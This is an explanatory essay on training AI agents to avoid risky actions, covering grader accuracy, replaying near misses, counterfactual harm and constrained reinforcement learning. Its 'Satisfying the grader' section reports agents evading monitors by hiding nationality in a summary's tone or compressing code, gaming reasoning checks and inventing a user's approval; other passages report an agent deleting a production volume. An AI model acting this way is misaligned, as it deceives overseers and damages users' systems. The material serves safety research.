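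Skipped checks were among the harder mistakes to find. In the category that covers missing checks and confirmations, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each missed about 48 percent of the risky steps, and they often misidentified the ones they did find. GPT-5.5 both located the step and named the category correctly only 17 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 12 percent.

The models also did worse with less of the record. GPT-5.5 caught 86 percent of the full unsafe runs, but only 45 percent when Wang and colleagues cut each run just after its first risky action. The cut removes any later mistakes as well as the results. The unsafe runs contain about 2.3 risky steps on average, and if GPT-5.5 had an independent 45 percent chance of catching each step, it would catch about 75 percent of runs with that many. The lost mistakes could therefore explain most of the drop, and hiding the results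 may reduce detection less than the raw figures suggest.

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) also cut each record at the faulty step, before the action takes effect. Their benchmark, TraceSafe-Bench, has more than 1,000 records covering 12 kinds of fault, including malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, leaked passwords and invented arguments. When GPT-5 mini had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" without further guidance, it flagged 86 percent of the faulty records and 83 percent of the sound ones, so it barely distinguished the two. Several specialized safety models flagged almost nothing.

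The best result came from Qwen3-14B when it had to choose among four broad kinds of risk or none. It caught 83 percent of the faulty records and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the sound ones. More specific questions helped the Qwen3 models a great deal but didn't help every model. Chen and colleagues also found that benchmark scores correlated strongly with skill at reading structured data (about 0.8) and hardly at all with resistance to harmful prompts (0.05). A developer choosing a grader should probably care more about whether it can follow a tool log than about how reliably it refuses harmful prompts.

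None of the 12 faults in TraceSafe-Bench is a skipped safety check, so the benchmark doesn't directly measure how well models find skipped checks. Models newer than those tested in these two benchmarks will probably do better.

A grader that misses half the skipped checks can still be useful if it misses them at random. In the customers_old example, the average penalty for guessing would be 25 instead of 50, still far more than the average loss of 6 from searching first. If the grader always misses the same kind of skipped check, training will favor skipping those checks, just as it favors a shortcut whose risk a critic underestimates. False alarms also cause lost work.

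### Satisfying the grader

The most common objection to process-based grading is that training rewards whatever earns a good grade, including looking careful. In Farquhar and colleagues' third problem, for example, a language model had to summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time, so an agent would earn more if it conveyed nationality in the summary without the monitor detecting it.

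Under ordinary training, the agent learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. The monitor found almost nothing to penalize, yet the agent's decisions were better than they could have been without knowing nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues changed an applicant from Welsh to English, the summary described the same income and expenses more critically. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the agent's decisions.

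In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still used tone. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality even before training. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to exploit a gap in what a monitor sees, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty taught it to hide.

Agents can also game a grader in simpler ways. Loye and colleagues deduct 0.6 from a run if the reasoning in its final response is empty, because an agent might otherwise leave it out to meet the safety criteria easily. An agent can still avoid the deduction by writing uninformative reasoning. A grader who looks for the user's approval in the agent's messages would have accepted the quotation that Claude Fable 5.1 made up.

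Developers can make it harder for an agent to fool its grader by having the grader rely on logs the agent can't edit and check for approvals in the user's own messages instead of the agent's account of them. They can also test the finished agent with a different grader from the one used in training. SafeSearch used the same language model to grade both training and testing, so its results don't fully show whether the answers became safer or only more likely to be rated safe by that model. A second grader may miss the same problems as the first, especially if both are language models, so people still need to read a sample of the runs that scored well.

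Farquhar and colleagues recommend more monitoring for present systems, but they warn that training a capable agent against a monitor can make bad behavior harder to detect. In their example, an agent whose monitor scans outgoing code for malicious programs learns to compress the code. This is a good reason to keep at least one monitor out of training. It only weakly supports going back to rewarding results alone, because agents can game results too, as the one that wrote worthless tests did.

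## Replaying a situation to see what could have happened

A grader can only estimate how much damage an action might have done. If developers can copy the system the agent was working in, they can repeat the action under different conditions and measure the damage. Turning a near miss into a risk estimate takes four steps:

1. Restore the system to its state just before the risky action.
2. Vary the facts the agent did not know, such as whether a database is the live one or a copy, and keep everything it had seen the same.
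3. Take the action and let the run continue.
4. Repeat this many times and average the harm.

For the agent that deleted customers_old after reading only its name, a developer could build 1,000 copies of the company's system. Since 1 in 20 files like this are in use, 50 of the copies would include a program that needs the file. The deletion does 1,000 in damage in each of those 50 and none in the rest, so the average damage is 50. That average is the same whether or not anyone needed the original file. For the agent that searched first and found nothing, the developer has to leave out every copy in which the search would have found something. That leaves 950 copies where the file is unused and 5 where the search misses the program that uses it, so the average damage drops to about 5.

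To restore the system exactly, *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding which step made an agent fail, re-executes every recorded action from the start and checks that each response matches the original byte for byte. It then replaces one action, lets the same agent continue, and compares the results with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and continues afresh. Without the placebo, a better result might only reflect a luckier continuation. The method changes the action and keeps the hidden facts the same, as Anthropic does when it reruns models from points in real transcripts. To estimate the risk of an action, a developer has to keep the action the same and change the hidden facts.

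Sometimes the agent doesn't need to run again. *Lumen-bench* (2026) takes tool calls that models have already made and executes them against a representative state, because a call that looks harmful may change nothing, such as one that filters records by a field none of them has. The PocketOS deletion was a single request, so a developer could send it to many versions of the hosting account, with the volume shared in some and separate in others, without calling the model again.

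If only a few replays are run, say ten, and all end without damage, the average harm is zero, which is probably too optimistic. *RESCUE* (2026), which replays a robot's state to find out whether an alarm was worth acting on, therefore assumes a success rate near the low end of the range consistent with its replays. With the same Jeffreys prior, ten replays without damage give an average risk estimate of 4.5 percent. That is more cautious than zero, but 45 times too high if the true risk is 1 in 1,000.

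The designer also has to decide how each replay continues after the action. *XMind* (2026), a driving system built on a language model, replays every available action under the same four traffic conditions, for four seconds each. After the action, it tries two simple driving policies, takes the lowest risk among those that avoid a collision, and averages this risk over the traffic conditions. This measures whether recovery was possible. For a training penalty, it seems fairer to let the agent itself continue, because an agent that never notices its mistakes takes a bigger risk by making them.

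### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed a statistical definition of harm that looks ready-made for this purpose. It compares what happened with what would have happened under some default action:

harm = the average of max(0, value under the default action − actual value)

Value means how good the result is for the person affected, and the average covers everything that could have happened under the default, given what did happen.

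The definition can distinguish between treatments that have the same survival rate. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while treatment B cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent of patients survive. But A harms nobody, while half of the patients B kills, or 10 percent of all patients, would have lived without it.

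The definition has a flaw as a training penalty, though, because it starts from the actual result, so a shortcut that did not fail scores zero. In the customers_old example, the default action is to search first. When the guess is right, the agent loses nothing and a search would have lost 1, so the harm is zero and the guess counts as a small benefit. When the guess is wrong, the agent loses 1,000. Nine times in ten, a search would have prevented that at a loss of 1, so the harm is 0.9 × 999, or about 899. An agent trained on this penalty would again learn about danger only from the runs that failed.

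Richens and colleagues also define an action's expected harm, which is the average harm over the results that could follow it. This average measures the risk taken, so for the guess it is 0.05 × 899, or about 45, however the guess turns out. The expected benefit, mostly the saved search, is about 1. They prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected value of the action minus that of the default. Here the difference is −44, the same 44 that the guesser gave up by not searching.

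The average measures the risk only if it includes the different ways the hidden facts could have turned out. The formula treats some facts as known context and others as uncertain. If a developer lists "nobody uses this file" as known context, the expected harm will be zero again.

Comparing with a default is still useful because it avoids blaming the agent for harm it didn't cause. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and can expect a return of $100, give or take $100. An assistant that penalizes all variation in her return will shrink or cancel the investment, but will never make an available trade that adds a guaranteed $10. It treats variation caused by the market as if it had caused that variation itself. An assistant that penalizes only the harm it causes never lowers her expected return.

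The penalty can also reduce expected harm with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues subtracted a multiple of expected harm from the value of each dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, in a model fitted to trial data. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the drug's effect by 2 percent.

Nobody can observe both what happened to a patient and what would have happened otherwise, so calculating harm requires a model of causes and effects. A simulator makes this much easier because it can run the action taken and the alternative with the same random events.

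### Vehicles and a default driver

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, used a simulator in this way to train vehicles. They tested the method on a rover driving through a U-shaped corridor with uncertain grip, and on a truck parking its trailer. Neither is road driving. At every state the vehicle reaches, the training program calculates how a default policy would have done from there. For the rover, the default is to brake as hard as possible and steer toward the middle of the corridor. The harm is then

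harm = the average of max(0, agent's violation − max(0, default's violation))

where a violation is the worst breach of a safety limit still to come, such as how far the vehicle crosses a wall, with later breaches counting for less. Training maximizes the usual reward while trying to hold the expected harm at zero, with a penalty weight that rises automatically if the agent keeps causing harm.

The comparison keeps unavoidable crashes from destabilizing training. A vehicle that begins a run too fast to stop will crash whatever it does. If training penalizes that crash, the penalty weight keeps rising and learning becomes unstable. Vaskov and colleagues' rule penalizes the vehicle only for making things worse than the default would have. They could therefore start half of the rover's runs in situations from which the default could not escape, which gives the agent plenty of experience near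 the boundary between safe and unsafe situations.

Whether a near miss counts as harm depends on how the method treats luck. The simulator gives the default policy the same random events as the agent for a few steps, and learned critics estimate what follows. A setting between 0 and 1 divides the weight between the recorded events and the critics' averages. Suppose the rover takes a corner too fast and stays on course because the grip happened to be good. With nearly all the weight on recorded events, the calculated harm is close to zero. With more weight on the averages, the method can still penalize the rover if the critics have learned that such corners tend to end badly.

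Vaskov and colleagues tested each trained vehicle from 20,000 random starting points. In the table, safe success covers only the starts from which the default would have stayed safe. Harm is the share of runs in which the agent did worse than the default.

| What training limited | Rover: safe success, harm | Truck: safe success, harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation | 96%, 6% | 79%, 23% |
| Probability of a violation | 97%, 4% | 92%, 19% |
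| Amount of harm | 96%, 5% | 93%, 11% |
| Probability of harm | 99%, 2% | 93%, 17% |

The limits on harm did best, although a different version won in each environment. The extra simulation and critics added 5 percent to the rover's training time and 25 percent to the truck's. A coding agent would probably need more extra training time, since a password leak takes longer to play out than a skid. The experiments measured only harm that occurred, so they don't show how many near misses remained.

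### A fixed charge for each action

Where no simulator exists, recorded cases can sometimes replace it. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train on past records after adjusting each outcome:

adjusted outcome = outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate is the probability that the chosen action turns out worse than a reference action for someone in that situation. It depends on the situation and the action but not on how the case ended, which is partly luck. A risky treatment therefore has the same harm rate whether or not the patient was lucky.

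If results follow a bell curve, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r) ÷ √(s² + s′² − 2ρss′))

where r and r′ are the average results of the chosen and reference actions, s and s′ are their standard deviations, and Φ converts the answer into a probability. The correlation ρ measures whether people who do well under one action would also do well under the other. No data can reveal it, because each person gets only one action at a time. Suppose the chosen action is better by 0.1 on average and both standard deviations are 0.2. The harm rate is then 36 percent if ρ is 0, 31 percent if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 1. Li and colleagues recommend trying several values.

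They applied the method to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four combinations of drugs. These are the results with ρ set to 0:

| Treatment policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 3.35 | 38% |
| Trained on outcomes only | 6.06 | 27% |
| With a harm charge, β = 3 | 5.32 | 12% |
| With a harm charge, β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

The larger charge cut the estimated harm by about three quarters and the outcome by 16 percent. Li and colleagues call the outcome comparable, which understates the drop. The training and the evaluation both rely on estimated harm rates, so the evaluation can't show whether those estimates were right.

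One simulation shows how a developer can set the penalty too high. With β at 0.1, average harm fell from 0.126 to 0.070 and the reward barely changed, from 2.30 to 2.26. Raising β to 0.3 reduced the harm to 0.047 and the reward to 2.06. At 0.9, the reward was 0.98, worse than choosing at random, and the harm was still 0.043.

The bell curve is a serious problem for rare disasters. The earlier shortcut, which fails once in 1,000 runs, is worth 0.1 less than the safe route on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. The formula therefore gives a harm rate of 51 percent, while the true rate is 0.1 percent. If the records contain no failure, the formula gives zero. Li and colleagues also offer a version that measures the size of the harm, but with the same bell curve it overstates the shortcut's expected harm by a factor of about 13.

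### What would have happened if the safety driver had not intervened

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has replayed situations from real roads. In 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators who could take over at any time. After a takeover, nobody knew whether the car would have crashed on its own. To find out, Waymo gave the car's position, speed and sensor recordings to the software version that had been driving, and simulated the next few seconds (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*). If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, a model of human reactions predicted how that person would have braked or swerved.

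Without the operator's takeover, more than 99.9 percent of these situations would still have led to no contact, but the rest changed the safety record a good deal. The data, which also cover 65,000 miles driven without an operator, contain 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of the simulated contacts replace real ones that would have been worse without the operator, and the other 27 never happened. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag were simulated, including the worst. In one of the five, a car comes the wrong way down the road at night. The simulated Waymo car brakes to a stop in its lane, and the other car hits it at 29 miles per hour.

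These replays find near misses, but they don't measure how near each one was. Waymo's model of human reactions produces one response to each situation, so a replay ends in either contact or no contact. If 30 percent of real drivers would have reacted too late but the modeled driver reacts in time, the result is still no contact. Schwall and colleagues say probabilistic versions are possible but more complex. The replays also start only where an operator took over, so they leave out close calls in which the operator didn't take over.

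Waymo (2026) describes a newer simulator that can generate whole scenes and vary both the car's actions and the road layout. One use is to check whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding, so replay can reveal needless caution as well as danger.

### Language models that imitate tools

Building a working copy of a bank or a hospital's record system is slow, so some researchers have a language model imitate it. The agent sends a command, and the model writes a plausible reply. ToolEmu, an early system of this kind, has 144 test cases and 36 sets of tools. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 12 models. In the test cases, the user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. For instance, an agent that has to give someone access for a delivery may not be able to tell which person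 the user meant.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the emulator ToolEmu takes about 15 minutes where a real sandbox takes about 8 hours. Human reviewers judged 68.8 percent of the failures ToolEmu identified to be real risks. If a developer trained an agent on these findings, nearly a third of the penalties could be for dangers that reviewers wouldn't consider real. The 68.8 percent figure covers only the failures ToolEmu flagged, so it doesn't measure how many dangers ToolEmu missed.

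ToolEmu can also invent a system state that makes failure likely, which helps to find dangers but exaggerates how often they occur. Suppose customers_old is a file in use in half of the emulator's replays, but the true rate is 1 in 20. The average damage from deleting it is then 500 instead of 50. To correct for this, a developer must know both rates and give each replay with the file in use a weight of 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1. This method, called importance sampling, allows the developer to concentrate on the dangerous cases and still get the right average.

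Testing agents on traps also makes it hard to see how much helpfulness they lose by being cautious. Bonagiri and colleagues told agents to quit whenever they could not rule out negative consequences. Safety rose by 0.40 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of the tasks. The emulator was designed to make every task risky, so these results are weak evidence of how the same instruction would affect ordinary work.

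Researchers have since measured realism more directly. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tools, written in ordinary code, with 50 recorded exchanges with Lark, an office application, starting from the same state. The simulated replies were roughly three times as similar to the real ones as those of a simpler simulator, which tended to give generic error messages. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses one language model as the simulator and another to compare its replies with real ones. Because the simulator cannot access the real system, the comparison checks session-specific details only for valid format and plausibility. One such detail is whether a staging volume also serves production, so a reply could get full marks for realism and still be wrong about the fact that determines how dangerous the deletion is.

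An unrealistic reply can also change the agent's behavior, because a model that recognizes a simulation may take risks it would otherwise avoid. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a detector that scores how likely each tool result is to be real.

### Branching in stages

Even with a perfect simulator, rare harm takes many runs to measure. Take the leaked password, which a thief steals once in 1,000 runs, after three steps that each have a probability of 0.1. With 1,500 complete runs, the typical error as a share of the true risk is

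√(0.999 ÷ (0.001 × 1,500)) = 82 percent.

There is also a 22 percent chance that no run ends in theft, in which case the estimate is zero.

A developer can use the same number of runs better by branching:

1. Start 500 runs with the password in the project file. About 50 will reach the shared store. Save their states.
2. Start 500 new runs from copies of those saved states. About 50 will reach the public site. Save those too.
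3. Start 500 runs from the public site and count the thefts.
4. Multiply the three fractions.

Each fraction has a typical error of √(0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 500)), or 13 percent. If the errors are independent, the error of the product is √3 times as large, about 23 percent. Matching this accuracy would take about 18,500 complete runs, each longer than a branch. The fractions also give the risk at each later stage.

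The method is called multilevel splitting, and it dates from the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). It saves more runs as failures get rarer. According to *SCARCE* (2026), measuring a 1 in 100,000 failure rate to within 10 percent takes about 10 million direct runs. Using five stages, each with probability 0.1, would take about 22,500 runs under the same ideal assumptions.

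In practice the errors may not be independent. The 500 runs in step 2 start from only about 50 different states, and if a few of those are much more dangerous than the rest, the estimate depends heavily on which ones turned up. The developer also has to define the stages. *SCARCE* points out that this usually takes expert knowledge of how the failure happens, and proposes a method that doesn't require that knowledge. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts splitting to rare outputs of language models. Neither paper deals with an agent that works through tools for hours.

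Branching would not have helped at PocketOS, because a single request caused the damage. There was no intermediate state to restart from, and the only uncertainty was what the volume contained.

### Choosing what to vary

In a case like that, the estimate depends almost entirely on the probability the developer assigns to the hidden fact. If the developer assumes that 1 in 200 files like customers_old are in use instead of 1 in 20, the replays average 5 instead of 50. The developer has to get the rate from a source other than the replays, such as a count of how often staging and production share a volume across many companies' accounts.

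Someone must also think to vary that fact, and the simulator has to allow whatever the real system allows. A simulator built from PocketOS's notes about its token would have rejected the deletion, but a copy of Railway's software would have accepted it and deleted the backups along with the volume. Replay can therefore reveal consequences that no grader had thought of, as long as it runs the real code rather than a description of it.

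Many systems can't be copied or restored. *ReplayRCA* requires an environment that always responds the same way to the same action and whose whole state is a plain data structure. A company can take a snapshot of its own test database, but it can't restore another company's servers to an earlier state or undo a customer's having read an email. To replay phone calls like those Pine AI's agent makes, developers would have to simulate the person on the other end, and the accuracy of the estimate would depend on how realistic that simulation was.

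Replaying every step would also take a lot of compute. With 100 replays per step, a 24-step run requires 2,400 partial runs. Developers could replay only the steps that a rule or grader flags, plus a random sample of the others, and train a safety critic on the average result for each replayed step. The critic would then learn from estimated risks, so training would not depend on failures occurring, and it could estimate the risk of steps that were not replayed.

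## Putting risk into the training objective

Rules, safety critics, graders and replays all produce a cost signal, a number measuring danger that the training program keeps separate from the task reward. The developer still has to decide how to combine the two. They can multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward, or they can cap the average cost. They can also give the worst runs more weight than the rest.

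| Method | What training maximizes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | average of (reward − λ × cost) | λ, the price of one unit of cost |
| Cap | average reward, provided that average cost ≤ d | d, the limit |
| Tail weighting | average return over the worst fraction α of runs | α, the fraction |

A run's return is its total score, including any damage or penalty that the score counts.

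A fixed penalty weight suits a developer who can say how bad a harm is. In the earlier example, the safe route earns 1.0, while the shortcut earns 1.1 but does 200 in damage once in 1,000 runs. If the penalty is this weight times the estimated probability of failure, the right weight is 200. Any weight above 100 would lead the agent to the safe route, so a rough figure would do.

Setting the penalty is easy there only because every number is known. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) points out that in a realistic problem nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too low, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots partly on runs imagined by a learned simulator, criticizes hand-chosen weights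 for the same reason.

One reason to choose a cap is that a developer who can't put a number on how bad a harm is may still know how much of it is tolerable. For instance, a company might accept one failure in 10,000 runs.

### A price that adjusts itself

Researchers call the usual setting of situations, actions and rewards a Markov decision process. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds one or more costs, each with a limit. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping the average total of each cost within its limit.

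With a limit of 1 failure per 10,000 runs, the agent can take the shortcut in 10 percent of runs, because 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. Its average reward is then 1.01. A fixed penalty per failure can't reliably produce this mixture, because the agent does best by always taking the shortcut if the penalty is below 100 and by never taking it if the penalty is above 100. At exactly 100, it does equally well however often it takes the shortcut.

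The usual solution is to let the price change during training. The price is then a *Lagrange multiplier*, and training maximizes

average reward − λ × (average cost − d)

while updating λ after each batch:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − d)).

When the measured cost is over the limit, the price rises, and when it is under the limit, the price falls.

Suppose the step size is 10,000 and the agent immediately switches to whichever route scores better. λ starts at 0, so the agent takes the shortcut in every run. The measured cost is 0.001, which is 0.0009 over the limit, so λ rises by 9 per update. After 12 updates λ is 108, the shortcut scores 0.992, and the agent switches to the safe route. Its cost is now zero, so λ falls by 1 per update. When λ reaches 99, the shortcut scores 1.001, and the agent takes it for one update, which raises λ back to 108. This cycle repeats, so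 the agent takes the shortcut in one update out of ten.

The agent meets the limit on average over this cycle, but at any moment it either always takes the shortcut or never does. A developer who stopped training at the wrong update would release an agent that always takes it. Real policies change more gradually, so the swings are usually milder, and developers can damp them. It is still worth measuring whether the finished agent meets the limit instead of relying on the average over training.

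*Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, by Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), uses a compromise between penalizing risk and capping it. The penalty is zero until the risk reaches the limit, then λ times the square of the excess. Because the penalty starts from zero at the limit, an agent that can gain by taking more risk will go slightly over. A larger λ makes the overshoot smaller.

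### What a cap allows

A cap can permit shortcuts that aren't worth taking. If a failure does 200 in damage, every permitted shortcut loses 0.1 on average, and the capped agent is worth 0.99 per run instead of 1.0. The cap has the same effect as treating a failure as 100 in damage, half the true amount. A developer who trusts the figure of 200 should instead use it as a fixed weight on the probability of failure.

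The limit also applies only to the average, so the agent need not spread its shortcuts evenly. If a tenth of its tasks come from hospitals, and skipping a check saves the most time in those tasks, it can skip the check in every one of them. Ray and colleagues mention stricter limits that other researchers have used. One sets a separate limit for each situation, and another limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds some threshold.

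A cap works better on estimated risk than on a count of failures. Suppose an agent takes the shortcut in 10 percent of runs, which is exactly what the cap allows. A batch of 500 runs then contains about 50 shortcuts. About 95 percent of such batches contain no failures, so the penalty weight falls even though the agent is already at the limit. Most of the others contain a single failure, which gives a measured rate 20 times the limit, and the penalty weight jumps. With an accurate risk estimate, the measured risk equals the limit and the penalty weight doesn't change.

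An inaccurate risk estimate changes how much risk the limit actually allows. If a safety critic estimates the shortcut's risk at 1 in 4,000, a limit of 1 in 10,000 permits the shortcut in 40 percent of runs, and the true failure rate is four times the limit. If the critic estimates the risk at 1 in 10,000 or lower, the limit permits the shortcut every time. In both cases, the agent would appear to be within its limit during training.

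### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues compared caps with ordinary training in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments that they built. A robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box, in a layout that changes at the start of every run. Some environments contain hazards, which are circles on the ground that have no physical effect but add a cost while the robot is inside one. The cost signal therefore records every shortcut across a hazard, even though none of them does any damage. Other objects, such as fragile vases, add a cost only when the robot touches or moves them.

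The comparison used 18 environments, with three training runs in each and a limit of 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms that do not take cost into account. Ray and colleagues also trained versions of both with a Lagrange multiplier. The fifth method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates a new penalty from scratch at each update. The figures below are averages relative to PPO, measured at the end of training except in the last column, which covers all of training.

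| Method | Task return | Amount over the limit | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier almost eliminated the excess cost, but it also cut the agents' return by 70 to 76 percent. The loss varied widely between robots. With TRPO, the simplest robot kept about 39 percent of its return. A four-legged robot earned almost nothing with either multiplier, although it had learned to walk well without a cost limit. Ray and colleagues, who included one of CPO's inventors, were surprised by CPO's poor result and attributed it to approximation errors in its updates.

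Later methods have lost less reward. Zhang and Guo's method scales down the reward as expected violations approach the limit. In their 2025 tests in six Safety Gym environments, PPO and CPO went far over the limit of 25. Their method and PPO with a multiplier roughly kept to it, and their method earned more reward of the two. They start training with twice the final limit and tighten it over 50 rounds. Without the looser early limit, the agent earned much less in one of the harder environments, so a strict limit from the beginning may stop an agent from learning the task at all.

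Ray and colleagues also discuss the objection that a cap only moves the problem, because someone must still define the cost correctly. They answer that people can teach an agent a cost in the same ways they teach it a reward, and that a cost is more likely than a reward to carry over to new tasks. A cost for hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, and a cost for deleting a volume without checking what uses it would apply to almost any coding task. The Safety Gym experiments didn't test this conjecture.

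### Capping the cost of language models' answers

The best-known use of caps for language models is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, normally trains a model to give the answers people prefer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Safe RLHF collects separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trains a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. It then maximizes the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost, using a multiplier that adjusts during training.

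A limit on the average is weaker than a limit on each answer. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that developers would ideally keep the cost of every answer at or below zero, but enforcing this is too hard with neural networks, so they limit the average instead. Nine answers with a cost of −1 can then offset a tenth with a cost of 9. Safe RLHF also uses a lot of memory and computing because it trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model.

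Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model will probably meet its limit. The high-confidence method, one proposed alternative, is meant to provide that guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper also proposes leaving the model unchanged and trading off reward against cost as the model writes its answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty.

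Group-relative training, which compares several attempts at the same task, creates a different problem for caps. Suppose four answers to a harmful request have a 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent probability of being harmful, and the reward for each is 1 minus that probability. Subtracting a penalty of 3 times the probability makes every gap between the scores four times as large. But the training program then divides the scores by their spread, which has also quadrupled, so the update is the same as with no penalty, however high the penalty's weight rises.

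*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is more general. When a program adds up the reward and all the penalties before rescaling, changing the weight of one danger also changes the effective weight of the reward and of every other danger. Girgis and colleagues rescale each score separately and then apply the weights, much as Li and Shi did with their step penalties. In a small grid with lava and a battery that could run down, this made training more stable than the usual order. They also tested the method on driving and mathematics.

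Rescaling a cost by its own spread can hide how severe it is, but setting a limit on the cost partly makes up for this. The program compares the limit with the unscaled cost, so the penalty keeps rising until the agent's actual rate of violations falls.

### When the scorer misjudges the rate

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, tested both problems, rescaling and inaccurate estimates, on a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model was allowed to help with at most 10 percent of harmful requests and refuse at most 10 percent of harmless ones. Another language model estimated the probability that each answer was harmful or a refusal.

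That scorer was fairly good at ranking answers but poor at estimating how common refusals were. Its estimates of refusal probability on harmless requests averaged 18 percent, when the true rate was 2 percent. Han shows that if the penalty for refusing settles at a steady value, the true rate equals the limit minus the scorer's average error. Here that would be 10 − 16, or −6 percent, which is impossible. The penalty therefore kept rising even though the model hardly ever refused, and the pressure not to refuse worked against the limit on harm.

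Han corrected the probabilities with a curve fitted to about 200 labeled answers per question. The results are averages over three training runs with separately rescaled scores, except for standard training, which has no limits.

| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits with the original estimates | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits with corrected estimates | 4.8% | 4.0% |

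The refusal figures come from only 100 requests. On a larger set of 400, the refusal rate was at most 2 percent. When Han instead combined the scores before rescaling them, the penalty weight rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the share of harmful answers did not fall and ended at 10.2 percent.

These results suggest that a developer who wants to cap risk should check a scorer's average, and that a few hundred labels may be enough to correct it. Correcting an estimate for a danger as rare as 1 in 1,000 would take far more labels. The limit also applies only to training requests. With a 5 percent limit, Han's model still gave harmful answers to 6.5 percent of new adversarial requests.

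It is less clear how much the self-adjusting penalty weight contributed. In one training run, a fixed weight of 2 resulted in 9.7 percent harmful answers. In another, the self-adjusting weight settled at about 2 and resulted in 7.1 percent. One run of each is not enough to tell whether the methods differ.

Answering one request is much simpler than completing a long task with tools. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) comes closer to agents' work, using simulated medical cases in which a model decides what to test, what to treat and when to refer a patient. Training with a cap improved both safety measures compared with ordinary group-relative training, but the agent still missed 82.1 percent of the referrals it should have made. To keep training stable, the researchers limited the safety multiplier to 6. Such a limit can make a cap unenforceable. In our example, with the multiplier limited to 6, the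 shortcut would score 1.094 and the agent would always take it.

### Giving the worst runs more weight

Penalties and caps on average harm treat ten small harms like one harm ten times as large. That may be wrong for a small firm with a single production database, because thousands of slightly faster repairs wouldn't make up for losing it. Tail weighting is meant for such cases.

The most common version is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction of runs:

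CVaR at level α = the average of R, given that R ≤ q

where R is the return and q is the value that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. At 5 percent, only the worst 50 of every 1,000 runs count. For the shortcut, these are typically one failure, with a return of 1.1 − 200 = −198.9, and 49 successes at 1.1. The average is about −2.9. The safe route always earns 1.0, so it wins easily.

CVaR at 5 percent gives a rare failure 20 times the weight it has in an ordinary average. The shortcut would then be worth taking only if it failed less than once in 40,000 runs, instead of once in 2,000. If the figure of 200 already reflects how badly the firm would suffer, using CVaR counts the severity twice.

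A milder approach keeps every run but gives the bad ones more weight. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) ranks the runs in each batch and weights them by rank. In its main setting, a run at the first percentile counts about ten times as much as one at the 99th. A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs then counts as though it happened about once in 208, and the shortcut scores about 0.14.

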